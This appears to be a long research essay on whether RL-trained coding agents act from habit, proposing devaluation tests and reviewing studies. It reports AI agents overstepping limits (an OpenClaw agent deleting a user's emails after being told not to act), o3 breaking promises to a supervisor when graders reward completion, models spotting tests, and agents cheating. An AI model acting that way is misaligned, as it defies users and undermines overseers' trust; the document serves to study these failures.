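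Training lengthened the routine less in the Claude Code harness than in OpenHands. With the same starting model and tasks, the average attempt in Claude Code grew only from about 41,000 to 51,000 tokens. Each harness had a single run, so some of the difference could be due to chance. Cao and colleagues saw a milder version of the OpenHands pattern in a different model. Its searches rose from three to four per attempt, and its rounds from 18 to 25. Their software also encouraged further searching by adding hints to the search results.

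Some evidence suggests that agents learn routines for a particular harness. Du and colleagues found that KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, which another team trained, scored 3.4 points higher than the model it started from in Claude Code, the harness for which its developers had reported results, but 0.4 points lower in OpenHands. Cao and colleagues found that two models trained in a fixed sequence of locating, repairing and testing struggled to follow tool-call instructions when they had to choose their own steps. Both results are consistent with habits, which should depend on the situation that triggers them, but a model with no habits could also do worse in an unfamiliar interface.

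### Training that made agents drop fewer requirements

Mehta and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made an agent pay more attention to each task's instructions, the opposite of what we would expect if it simply taught the agent to run through a routine. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks whose specifications list concrete requirements, including restrictions and things that must stay unchanged. Hidden checks test these requirements, and the reward is the fraction of the requested checks that pass, but it drops to zero if the agent breaks any protected behaviour. For example, an attempt that passes 3 of 12 requested checks earns 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks an existing feature earns nothing.

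After training, the model improved on all six outside benchmarks. Its score on DeepSWE, which tests adding new features to existing projects, rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. Mehta and colleagues compared records of the old and new models on the same tasks. One task listed 20 requirements, and the eighteenth was to make two functions methods of a particular object. The old model wrote working functions but put them in the wrong place, and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them on the required object and passed every test.

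Another case comes closer to a rule such as "do not commit". The task was to stop a website's page layout from shifting while preserving the visible elements. The old model stopped the shifting partly by deleting two components. The trained model first noted what it was not allowed to change, then worked within those limits.

This evidence is weaker than the benchmark scores. Mehta and colleagues chose their cases from tasks that the old model had failed and the trained model solved, and they did not count how often either model dropped requirements overall. They also work for Surge AI, the company that built the training tasks. Still, the trained model's median attempt on DeepSWE took 98 steps, down from 150, so reinforcement learning does not necessarily make routines longer.

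These tasks did vary *F* in the earlier formula, since each specification required different things and an agent that ignored them lost reward. Mehta and colleagues' results are compatible with the argument about commits because their graders checked the finished software, which doesn't show whether an agent obeyed a rule against committing. It is an open question whether practice in following specifications carries over to following rules of that kind.

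### Following instructions after training on something else

Several studies of mathematical and other reasoning suggest that training on these tasks does little to improve instruction following, or even harms it. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, review work in which models became worse at following instructions after training that rewarded long reasoning or a correct final answer. The problem was greatest in long responses, where the model has to keep to a format for longer. But the review also cites gains on unfamiliar instructions when the reward covered instruction following itself.

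*Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which training on mathematics alone barely changed how often an 8-billion-parameter model followed instructions. On problems that also specified a format, correct answers, which the reward measured, rose from 35.9% to 47.2%, while responses that obeyed the format went from 25.0% to 25.3%. On a second set of problems, which restricted the model's reasoning, compliance went from 23.9% to 23.5%.

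Developers can also limit the damage by choosing the order of training stages. Yang and colleagues put instruction following first and software engineering last. Their model scored 83.1% on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, after the first stage and 82.9% at the end. In a stage in between, the model learned from its own best earlier versions to recover lost skills, so the result does not show that the later training was harmless by itself. In a separate comparison, training on human preferences both with and without written reasoning reduced instruction following, and they could not fully reverse the drop.

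Most of these tests check whether a single response meets a constraint such as a word limit. They are weak evidence of whether an agent will still follow a workflow rule it read eighty rounds earlier.

### Fewer alternatives, from the first word

Wei and colleagues also show that training can narrow what a model does even as its average score improves. They asked two small models each question 32 times, before and after training on mathematics, and scored how well the answers followed instructions. On the IFEval benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model's average success rate rose by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of questions it answered successfully at least once in 32 tries fell by 9.8 points. They found the same pattern with the second model and on a second benchmark.

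The two results fit together because the model became more consistent. Questions it had sometimes answered well tended to become ones it always or never answered well. A later round of GRPO can't improve the model on the questions it never answers well, because when all 32 attempts fail, each gets an advantage of zero. If a coding agent came to commit in nearly every session, training it to stop could be difficult for the same reason, since GRPO can only reinforce leaving changes uncommitted if the agent sometimes does so.

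Wei and colleagues also examined where in a response training changed the model most. They gave the original and trained models the same partial texts and compared their probabilities for the next token. The difference was greatest at the first token in every combination of model, training and benchmark. On competition mathematics problems, it was 10 to 107 times as large there as in the middle of the response. At the places that changed most, the trained model's most likely token was usually among the original model's top three, so training mainly reordered tokens that the original model already ranked highly. The first token was sometimes an exception. Training on format instructions made "Answer" the most likely first word for mathematics problems, although the original models had given the new most likely first tokens average probabilities of only 1.9% and 0.4%.

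The first word affected what followed. The format-trained models solved more problems in 32 tries when the researchers forced them to start as the original models would have, or with step-by-step reasoning. Forcing the original models to start like the format-trained ones made one of them perform worse, but not the other. The researchers also taught a model to open with reasoning before they trained it on format instructions. After 70 steps it still gave a direct answer only 3.3% of the time, but by step 100 it always gave one.

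These experiments covered only mathematics and formatting, with one training run per configuration. An agent starts a new response after every tool result, so it also chooses between a commit and a final message at the start of a response. If the same pattern holds there, a small change in the first few tokens could determine whether the agent commits, without changing its understanding of the user's rule. However, Wei and colleagues did not test agents, and a response late in a session follows far more text than an answer to a mathematics problem does.

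### A method without planning can train a planner

The argument so far rests on an inference from the training method to the trained model's behaviour, which can fail. GRPO involves no planning, but it doesn't limit how the model computes an action. If planning leads to more passing tests, the update strengthens planning.

Two models could both learn to commit, but for different reasons. One commits because passing tests trigger the action. The other commits because it reads that only committed code counts and infers that an uncommitted fix would earn no reward. On every task like the one in the example, they act the same way and receive the same reward. We can't tell which of them an algorithm has produced just from knowing that it is model-free.

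Some of the evidence points to planning. In one of Mehta and colleagues' test tasks, the trained model had to write a program to decompress files without any compressed files to test it on. It first wrote a compressor, which it needed only to make test files, although none of its training tasks had involved compression. Cao and colleagues removed the special search tool their agent had used throughout training, and the agent did about as well by searching in other ways.

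Du and colleagues' agents also wrote more reasoning between actions as training went on. In OpenHands, reasoning grew from 22% to 39% of the text they produced. One might instead expect a habit to need less thought with practice. This evidence is weaker because, as Tu and colleagues caution, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

An agent that plans its solution to a hard problem may still finish with an unplanned routine, because control can differ between steps of the same task, as it did in the mice with long training. An experimenter can tell which kind of control produces a commit only by testing the agent when committing no longer achieves anything, because the two imagined models would behave differently only then.

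## A devaluation test for coding agents

To test whether a coding agent still commits when committing no longer achieves anything, an experimenter first has to identify what a commit normally achieves. A rat's lever press produces a pellet, while a commit has several results. The experimenter has to make those results worthless without making the rest of the task pointless.

A benchmark score can't replace a devaluation test. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) describes a comparison between two ways of controlling a robot's movement: a policy trained by reinforcement learning and a simple fixed rhythm that ignored the robot's sensors. Both did well on the usual benchmarks. They differed only when researchers added noise to the sensors, which made the trained policy perform much worse but didn't affect the fixed rhythm.

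### The pieces of the test

The test counts commits that the agent makes after its last edit without being asked. It excludes commits made in the middle of a task, because they give the agent a version to return to if a later edit goes wrong.

The outcome is harder to identify. A commit adds an entry to the project's history, which colleagues may read later or use to undo the change. In training, it may also have earned reward, if the grader tested only committed code. For a rat, the pellet is both what it wants and what trained it, but for a coding agent these can differ. An agent that commits for the user's benefit should stop when the user has no use for the history. An agent that commits because it believes a grader will test only committed code has no reason to stop then, though it is also acting for a result. The experimenter therefore has to rule out the grader as a reason, or at least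 find out what the agent believes about it.

The devaluation can be a sentence in a project file. It should make the record of the fix worthless while leaving the fix as useful as before. In both conditions, the agent reads that a script copies the edited files to the reviewer when the session ends. In the first, it also reads that the team keeps the branch and reads its history. In the second, it reads that the script deletes the branch and its history. Both versions mention the copying because an agent told only "We delete this branch after the session" might conclude that its fix will be deleted too.

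Like the rats, the agent must get no feedback during the test. This is easier to arrange with a model than with a rat, because the experimenter can freeze the model's weights and start each run in a new session with a single task. The agent can then make its first choice hundreds of times without learning from earlier runs.

Some tests on simulated learners measure how much of an old behaviour survives new experience, whereas a devaluation test checks whether the behaviour changes before the agent has experienced the change in reward. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), an agent chose between a lever with a 50% chance of giving a reward of 1 and leisure, which always gave 0.1. The lever stopped giving rewards after between 100 and 2,000 rounds, and the researchers measured how often the agent pressed it at the end of 750 more rounds. *Bad Habits* (2023) reports that agents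 trained by reinforcement learning can carry on with a routine when the context has changed, but those agents were not language models and could not read a note about the change.

A new session also removes routines that formed during the previous one. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents several groups of interchangeable tools and silently changed which group worked. DeepSeek V4 Pro called the same combination of groups on every turn in half of the periods after such a change, and GPT-5.5 did so in 9%. Nobody had trained the agents on these tools. Their routines came from the record of the session, so they are not evidence of what reinforcement learning puts into the weights.

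Finally, the test needs a comparison copy of the model. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) points out that a model, unlike a person, can be copied exactly, so an experimenter can keep a version that never had the training. For a coding agent, this would be the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. But that comparison shows only that the training as a whole changed something. To show that rewarding commits caused the change, the experimenter needs two copies that train on the same tasks for the same number of updates. One copy's grader tests only committed code, while the other's tests the files on disk whether or not the agent has committed them.

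### Forbidden, worthless or unnecessary

There are three ways to give an agent a reason not to commit, and only two of them test for habit. They are easier to tell apart with a formula for what a commit is worth:

[P(record | commit) − P(record | no commit)] × worth of the record − cost of committing

In contingency degradation, experimenters reduce the difference in brackets to zero. Here, that difference is how much a commit raises the chance that the project's history will include a record of the change.

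| Change | What the agent reads | Difference in brackets | Worth of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The team keeps this branch and reads its history | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| Forbidden | The same, plus "do not commit" | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| Worthless | A script deletes this branch and its history | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 |
| Unnecessary | A script commits all changes when the session ends | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |

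Banning commits tests obedience, because a commit would still be as useful as before. Making the record a commit creates worthless is outcome devaluation. Telling the agent that a script will commit the changes anyway tests contingency, because the record keeps its value but the agent's own commit adds nothing. This differs from the rat experiments, since the rats learned about free food over many sessions and the agent learns about the script from one sentence. An experimenter could make the two cases more similar by letting the agent find the script's earlier commits in the project's history.

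Taken together, the three changes separate several explanations.

| Why the agent commits | Forbidden | Worthless | Unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants the record, and it obeys bans | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| It values the record above the user's request | Commits | Stops | Stops |
| A standing rule tells it to commit finished work | Stops if the ban outranks the rule | Commits | Commits |
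| It has a habit that a ban can hold back | Stops | Commits | Commits |
| It has a habit that a ban cannot hold back | Commits | Commits | Commits |

An agent can obey a ban and still have a habit, just as a person who always locks the door can leave it unlocked when asked. It can also break a ban for reasons other than habit.

Rule-following can look exactly like a habit that a ban suppresses. An agent whose system prompt tells it to commit finished work may keep doing so when the record is worthless, because the rule makes no exception for worthless records. Psychologists have found that people respond less to changed consequences when they are following a stated rule, and *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies* (Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt, 2026) reports the same pattern in ChatGPT. To separate the two explanations, the experimenter removes the rule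 from the prompt. An agent that was following the rule should then return to its default, while a habit should persist.

The prompt for a devaluation test has to make clear in every condition that ending with uncommitted changes is acceptable. Otherwise, an agent might treat a session without a commit as a failure. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 200 bug reports for bugs that an earlier commit had already fixed. The agents changed working code in 35% to 65% of the cases. When GPT-5.4 mini was told to reproduce the bug first, the share of cases in which it left the code alone fell from 60.5% to 47.5%. The share rose to 88.5% when the instructions also said that it could abstain if there was nothing to fix. This suggests that agents made many of the unnecessary edits because they treated a task without an edit as a failure.

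### Why a useless commit needs a cost

Suppose the agent reads that a script will delete the branch, and commits anyway. If committing has no downside, this does little to show that the agent is acting out of habit. A careful engineer might also commit just in case, because notes in project files go out of date, scripts fail and colleagues change their minds.

Suppose a missing record would lose the team an hour if somebody needed it, and a commit takes one second. Committing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that someone needs the record exceeds 1 in 3,600. Hardly any note in a project file could make an agent sure enough that nobody will need the record to justify skipping the commit. If each commit instead starts an automated build that holds up the reviewer for thirty minutes, committing is worthwhile only when the chance exceeds one half. An agent that still commits either strongly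 distrusts the note or isn't weighing the result of committing at all.

A commit has to take the same amount of time in all conditions. If it took extra time only when the record was worthless, the agent might stop committing because of the delay, and the test wouldn't show whether it had considered the record's value. With the numbers above, a commit that the team needs is still worth making, since it takes half an hour and saves an hour.

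The note should state only what happens after a commit and leave the agent to draw the conclusion. Wording such as "Please avoid triggering builds" would amount to a ban on committing.

### Schulz and Scheuber's proposal

The most detailed published plan for a devaluation experiment on a language-model agent comes from psychiatry. Schulz and Scheuber ask when an experiment on an AI agent can provide evidence about a human disorder. They use the example of compulsivity, in which people repeat an action despite its unwanted consequences. They compare two explanations, weak goal-directed control and excess habit, as in the dispute over the patients in the shock task.

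In Schulz and Scheuber's test, an agent earns rewards for giving the right responses to cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains at length. The experimenters then make one outcome worthless, either by telling the agent so or by setting that outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without saying so. They test both copies without feedback. Schulz and Scheuber think a language model could show goal-directed learning in such a task, because GPT-3 showed signs of planning in a text-based choice task.

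If the agent keeps responding for the worthless outcome, three further tests tell the accounts apart.

| Test | Weak goal-directed control predicts | Excess habit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Brief against extended training | The agent ignores devaluation about equally after both | It ignores devaluation only after extended training |
| Asking which outcome each response earns | Its knowledge is impaired | Its knowledge is intact |
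| Silencing the pathway from cue to response | It still ignores devaluation | It responds to devaluation again |

Comparing training lengths needs some care with a coding agent, because GRPO stops strengthening commits once the agent commits in every attempt. If an agent still responds to devaluation after extended training, this could be the reason. An experimenter should record how many updates favoured committing, as well as the length of training.

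In the knowledge test, the experimenter would ask the coding agent, in a separate session, what will happen to the branch and what an uncommitted change is good for. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) follow a similar principle in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They gave models tasks such as building the tallest possible tower from blocks, tested separately how well each model could measure a block or compare two arrangements, and calculated how well it would have done if it had fully used those abilities. They count a model as fully goal-directed if it makes full use of its abilities, even if it measures blocks badly. They also tried counting how often a model repeated a measurement, as a sign of persistence, but acknowledged that the count could not distinguish habitual from deliberate repetition.

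Correct answers on the knowledge test don't show that training created a habit, though. The Decoder reported an experiment in which language models worked out the best action 87% of the time but, in 58% of those cases, chose a different one, usually an action that had worked before. If models have this gap before anyone trains them to commit, it will also appear in a devaluation test. Testers need the comparison copy to measure how much of the gap the training added.

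Unlike a rat, a language model has read about habits, including what people do after long practice, and could reproduce that pattern from its reading. Schulz and Scheuber address this problem with a "told copy", which is the model as it was before training, given either some of the training examples or a description of the training in its context. For a coding agent, the description might be that thousands of tasks earned a reward only when the agent had committed its fix. The told copy then takes the same test.

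If the told copy, which only reads about the training, also keeps committing when the record is worthless, then the description is enough to produce the behaviour, and the result is no evidence that reward created a habit. If the told copy stops while the trained copy keeps committing, the training had an effect that the description did not. Schulz and Scheuber add that the told copy must first show on another task that it can use such a description, since a small model may be unable to. With coding agents, the thousands of training trajectories don't fit into any context window, so the told copy sees only a sample or a summary, and a different sample might have had more effect.

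Reward can also strengthen a character that the model learned from its pretraining text. A coding agent might now act more like a conscientious engineer who never leaves work unsaved, and such an engineer would commit even to a branch that will be discarded. To check this, the experimenter tells an untrained copy to play that character and sees whether it commits as persistently as the trained one. Training might also have damaged the model's general abilities, so the experimenter should check that the trained copy does as well as before on unrelated tasks.

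Silencing is the most informative of the tests because it changes only the agent's internal activity and not the text it reads, so nothing the agent has read about habits can explain a change in its behaviour. The equivalent in rodents is switching off the outer striatum. In a coding agent, researchers would have to find and suppress the activity through which passing tests lead to a commit. If a habit was the problem, the agent should then commit when the team will read the history, but not when a script will delete it. If the agent stops committing in both cases, it has only lost the ability to finish its work.

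This test works only if the agent has separable goal-directed and habitual components, and nobody knows whether a large language model does. If the components can't be separated, Schulz and Scheuber count the test as not done and rely on the behavioural tests instead. Those are weaker evidence, because an agent might produce the expected pattern having learned it from text about habits. To check for this, the researchers would ask models from other developers to predict the results beforehand, and they would not count a result that all of those models predict as evidence for an account.

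Schulz and Scheuber have not run this experiment. They reviewed 43 published studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce comparable states in them, and none used a told copy. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published devaluation experiment on a coding agent, with or without these controls.

### One set of numbers, two verdicts

Suppose someone ran the test and got these results (the numbers are invented). Before reinforcement learning, the agent commits in 60% of runs when the team will read the history and in 10% when the history is worthless. After training, those rates rise to 98% and 55%.

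| | History matters | History worthless | Drop in percentage points | Relative drop | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 50 | 0.83 | 2.6 |
| After training | 98% | 55% | 43 | 0.44 | 3.7 |

The relative drop is the share of commits that devaluation removes. It was (60 − 10)/60 = 0.83 before training and (98 − 55)/98 = 0.44 after it, so the agent seems to have become much less sensitive to what a commit is worth. A researcher using this measure would probably report that training had produced a habit.

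Log-odds lead to the opposite verdict. The log-odds of an action with probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is the score *z* from the earlier example of a training update. Before training, the gap between the two conditions is

ln(0.60/0.40) − ln(0.10/0.90) = 0.41 − (−2.20) = 2.6

and afterwards it is

ln(0.98/0.02) − ln(0.55/0.45) = 3.89 − 0.20 = 3.7

On this scale, telling the agent that the history is worthless had a larger effect after training than before. But the agent's default changed even more. Its tendency to commit when the history matters rose from 0.41 to 3.89, so the trained agent still committed to the worthless history in 55% of runs. If devaluation had subtracted only 2.6, as it did before training, the agent would have committed in 78% of them.

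A stronger default and a weaker effect of the information are therefore different findings, though either can leave an agent making commits that nobody needs. If only the default has grown stronger, a more emphatic note or a greater downside to committing could still stop the agent, but emphasis would achieve little if the information has lost its effect.

Another weakness of the relative drop is that the result depends on whether we count the runs in which the agent committed its changes or those in which it left them uncommitted. Before training, devaluation raised the uncommitted share from 40% to 90%, a factor of 2.25. After training, it raised the share from 2% to 45%, a factor of 22.5, which makes the agent seem ten times as sensitive as before. The gap in log-odds is the same size whichever runs we count.

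*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses log-odds for a related reason. It measures how far a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes a grader rewards, and a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move in percentage points, however strong the influence on it. Log-odds become infinite if the agent commits in every run, so the paper calculates each rate as if there had been one extra run with the behaviour and one without.

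Log-odds suit an agent that adds up the reasons for and against a commit, but they aren't the correct scale in general. Another agent might act from habit in some runs and weigh the outcome in the others, and never commit to a worthless history when it weighs the outcome. All the commits that remain after devaluation would then come from habit, whose share would have grown from 10% of runs to 55%. The same four numbers fit this agent just as well, and it has acquired a habit. Perez and Dickinson's model of the rat is close to this second reading, since it also measures habit by the responses that remain after devaluation.

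Lengthening the delay that each commit causes could distinguish the two agents. If the delay rises from thirty minutes to three hours, an agent that adds up reasons should commit to the worthless history less and less often. An agent that acts from habit in 55% of runs should stay at about 55% however long the delay becomes. Researchers should therefore test several delays and publish the raw rates, so that readers can apply either scale.

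### Enough runs, and other wordings

Models choose their words partly at random, so one session says little about an agent's tendency. The number of runs that a test needs depends heavily on the condition in which the agent nearly always commits. With *n* runs in each of the four conditions, the standard error of the change in the log-odds gap is approximately

√(sum over the four conditions of 1/(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)))

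In the invented example, the gap grew by 1.1. With 100 runs per condition, the standard error is 0.84 and the 95% confidence interval is −0.6 to 2.7, so an experimenter could not tell whether sensitivity had risen or fallen. With 400 runs per condition, the interval narrows to between 0.3 and 1.9. Nearly three quarters of the uncertainty comes from the 98% condition, where the estimate depends on the two runs out of 100 in which the agent did not commit. If there had been one such run, the gap after training would have been 4.4, and with four it would have been 3.0. An experimenter can reduce this uncertainty by adding runs to that condition or choosing tasks in which the agent commits less reliably.

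The runs should also cover many different tasks, and the report should show how results vary between runs. Ye ran each model sixteen times. In some sessions DeepSeek V4 Pro settled early on tools that worked, in others it settled on tools that didn't, and it kept to its choice either way, so its average described hardly any single session. An agent that commits in 55% of runs might be about as likely to commit as not in every repository, or it might always commit in some and never in others.

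Ye also split each session into branches and left the working tools unchanged in some of them. The devaluation test needs the same kind of control, in which the agent reads a note of the same length, in the same place, that doesn't change the value of the commit. Otherwise, the presence of a note alone could explain the difference.

The word "delete" might itself make an agent cautious, whatever is being deleted. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, accounts for this by pairing both risky-sounding and harmless words with both risky and harmless actions. Across ten models, the wording made some more willing to act and others less. A similar test for commits would use four notes. One would announce the deletion of the agent's branch, and another the deletion of an old branch unrelated to the task. The other two would describe the same events without the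 word "delete". A goal-directed agent's behavior should depend only on what happens to its own branch.

Models may answer consistently even when a note is unclear. In *DelegationBench*, models made the same decision in all five repeats for about 78% of the scenarios where human annotators agreed, and for about 81% of those where they disagreed. Several people should therefore read each note first and say whether a commit would still be useful.

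The test also needs a control action, another closing step that training never rewarded. This could be writing a changelog entry, with a note telling the agent that nobody reads the changelog. If the trained agent keeps making useless commits but stops writing useless changelog entries, the change is specific to commits. If it keeps doing both, training may have made it worse at using such notes in general. The two actions should be about equally common at the start, or the choice of scale will again affect the comparison. A sentence in the prompt encouraging changelog entries could raise their rate.

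### When the agent notices the test

Repositories rarely contain a note saying that nobody will ever read a branch's history, so a capable model may suspect a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. Højmark and colleagues saw this when they stated the preferences of graders and users directly in the prompt. In one case, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between the two sets of preferences as a test and wrote its code in the style the users preferred.

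Reading the model's reasoning helps find some of these cases, but not all. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8 during training, which found internal signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt never mentioned grading and the model wrote nothing about it. It is safer to put the information where a developer would normally put it, such as in the script that cleans up old branches. The agent may not read it there, so the harness has to record whether the agent opened the file.

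A more thorough method gives the model the information through training instead of the prompt. Højmark and colleagues trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, written as if some claim were true. In one version, the grader prefers one coding style and the users prefer another. In the other, these preferences are swapped. The documents describe only what each party wants, never how models behave, so a model can't copy the behaviour from them. Two copies of the same model are each trained on a different version, and the difference in their behaviour shows whose wishes they follow.

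The two preferences have to conflict because, in early trials by Højmark and colleagues, when the documents described only one party's wishes, the models assumed that others wanted the same. A copy that learned only that graders ignore commits might likewise conclude that users don't care about them. In a commit test, the documents could describe a grader that tests only committed code and users who want their changes left uncommitted, or the reverse.

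Of the experiments completed so far, this one is the most similar to a devaluation test on a coding agent. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran it on an early and a late training checkpoint of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, both from before any safety training. In one coding task, the model had to break a promise to its supervisor to finish. The early checkpoint broke the promise in 40% of runs when it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks, and in 24% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The late checkpoint broke it in 87% and 9% of runs, respectively. The gap therefore grew on either scale, from 16 to 78 percentage points and from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. Across fourteen coding tests of style, the influence of the grader's supposed preferences also tended to grow with training, while results for conflicts between other parties changed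 little.

The late checkpoint's promise-breaking depended far more on what it believed about the reward than the early checkpoint's did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if reinforcement learning had turned breaking the promise into a habit. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty. But this can't explain a difference of 78 percentage points between two copies of the late checkpoint.

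The 2026 forum post *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether this result carries over to everyday use. It separates "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit" by whether a behaviour responds to new evidence in the prompt. Its examples of reflexes are verbal tics and a tendency to make work look more successful than it is. The author reports that it is easy to get Claude Opus to agree that the user dislikes this tendency, but nearly impossible to make it stop. That amounts to an informal devaluation test with a knowledge check, but without counted runs or a comparison copy. A commenter who had worked on the o3 experiment objected that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants. The author accepted this and maintained only that the annoyances of ordinary use are of another kind.

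Both could be right, because control can differ from one step of a task to the next. The post predicts reflexes where the same behaviour earns reward almost everywhere, so the model never has to work out what to do. Breaking a promise earns reward only in particular circumstances, but committing at the end of a task could be a reflex if the model's training always rewarded it. We therefore can't infer from the o3 result how a test of commits would turn out.

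## Other reasons an agent ignores an instruction

An agent that commits code after the user told it not to may not be acting out of habit. The harness may have dropped the rule from the session, another instruction may have outranked it, the agent may have weighed it against something it values, or the agent may be copying what human programmers do. Each explanation predicts that a particular change to the session or the model would alter how often the agent commits.

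### A rule that drops out of the session

The best-known case of a lost rule involved email rather than code. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. In her real inbox, the agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, although AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt. Yue said that the size of the real inbox had triggered compaction and that her instruction was lost in the process.

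Some details don't fit this explanation. Willison reproduces the messages in which Yue told the agent to stop, from "Do not do that" at 6:01 PM to "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Compaction is unlikely to have removed messages she sent while the agent was deleting, though the harness may not have passed them on in time. Yue had also removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but she wasn't sure she had found them all. When she later asked whether it remembered her rule, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it," according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). That reply is poor evidence that the rule was still in the agent's context when it deleted the messages, because her question had just restated it.

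Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation in 100 sessions with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent could list, read and delete emails, and had the same rule against acting. After 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted the session into a summary, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions. The agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the summary had lost the rule, and in 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary had kept it.

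In the other 47 sessions without the rule, the agent deleted nothing. Losing a rule removes a constraint, but what the agent does next depends on its default behavior and on the rest of the summary. In one session, the summary had also redescribed the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. If a coding agent loses the rule "do not commit" and then commits, we still don't know why it commits when nothing forbids it, though the reason could be a habit.

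Rules about how to work seem especially easy to lose in compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. The resulting summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the limits on what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building by rereading its files, but a rule such as "do not commit" may exist only in the conversation.

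Overall, the summaries in those sessions kept 81% of the constraints. When Wang and colleagues tested 126 constraints from GitHub issues, no compaction method kept more than 28.6% of them. They mostly used smaller open models, and models differ widely in how many constraints their summaries keep. In another experiment by Salle and colleagues, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of a task's three rules against cheating, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

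In that experiment, the agents that cheated started cheating before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't explain why they started. The same check works for commits, because the harness's record shows what was in the model's context when it committed. If the rule was there, something other than its loss caused the commit.

### A rule that fades while still in view

An agent can also become less likely to follow a rule that is still in its context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) gave models eight formatting rules early in a scripted debugging session, then asked for a long report 5 to 25 turns into the session. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, yet it included a required incident number every time. Gamage concludes that models follow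 prohibitions less as a session goes on but keep following requirements, though the detailed results are more mixed. Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks fell to 53%, but it never dropped below 90% for bans on the first person and on the word "however", and Gemma 4 31B obeyed every rule almost perfectly.

Agents may also follow an instruction less reliably as a session goes on. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of them with a rule that every new or changed function must begin with the comment "// @tracked". Without the rule, the models never wrote this comment. With it, the odds that they complied fell by about 5.6% with each further function in a session, though much of the decline came within the first three or four. McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and had not planned to test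 it. The models had no trained routine of writing some other marker that competed with the rule, so an agent that obeys a rule early in a session and breaks it later isn't necessarily falling back on a habit.

Repeating the rule just before the action tests for both loss and fading. When Wang and colleagues restated Yue's rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. *OpenDev*, a coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), inserts short reminders at the points where it would otherwise tend to go wrong. Its developers got noticeably better compliance when the reminders had the user role instead of the system role.

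In *OPRD*, Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran a small model on 200 repository tasks with and without reminders. With reminders, it made fewer errors of all four kinds they counted. Many of the reminders pointed to a tool's error message or an unchecked edit, so repeating forgotten rules can't explain all of the improvement. The two runs also started separately and could have diverged by chance. Their training method suggests a more controlled comparison, in which a second copy of the model reads the same session with a reminder inserted, and the researchers compare the probabilities that the two copies give to the next token.

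To apply this to commits, an experimenter would save a session just before the agent's closing steps and continue it many times, half the time after repeating "do not commit" and half the time after a neutral sentence of the same length. If commits are much rarer after the reminder, the rule had probably been lost or had faded. Restoring the rule to its original place instead of adding it at the end would distinguish the two, because that fixes a loss but not fading. If the agent commits just as often after the reminder, a missing rule was not the problem. Even if the reminder works, the agent may still have a habit, since a ban can suppress a habit without removing it.

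### Another instruction wins

An agent may read the user's rule but follow a different one. The system message for codex-1 instructs the model to commit and, if a pre-commit check fails, to fix the problem and try again. OpenAI meant users to be able to adjust such defaults, for example by asking Codex to skip tests when time is short. However, Cursor's staff warn in *Web UI triggered self hosting agent inconsistency* that the model may rank a soft "please don't commit" below the system prompt. They recommend listing the exact git commands that the agent must not run, which also leaves little room for misreading.

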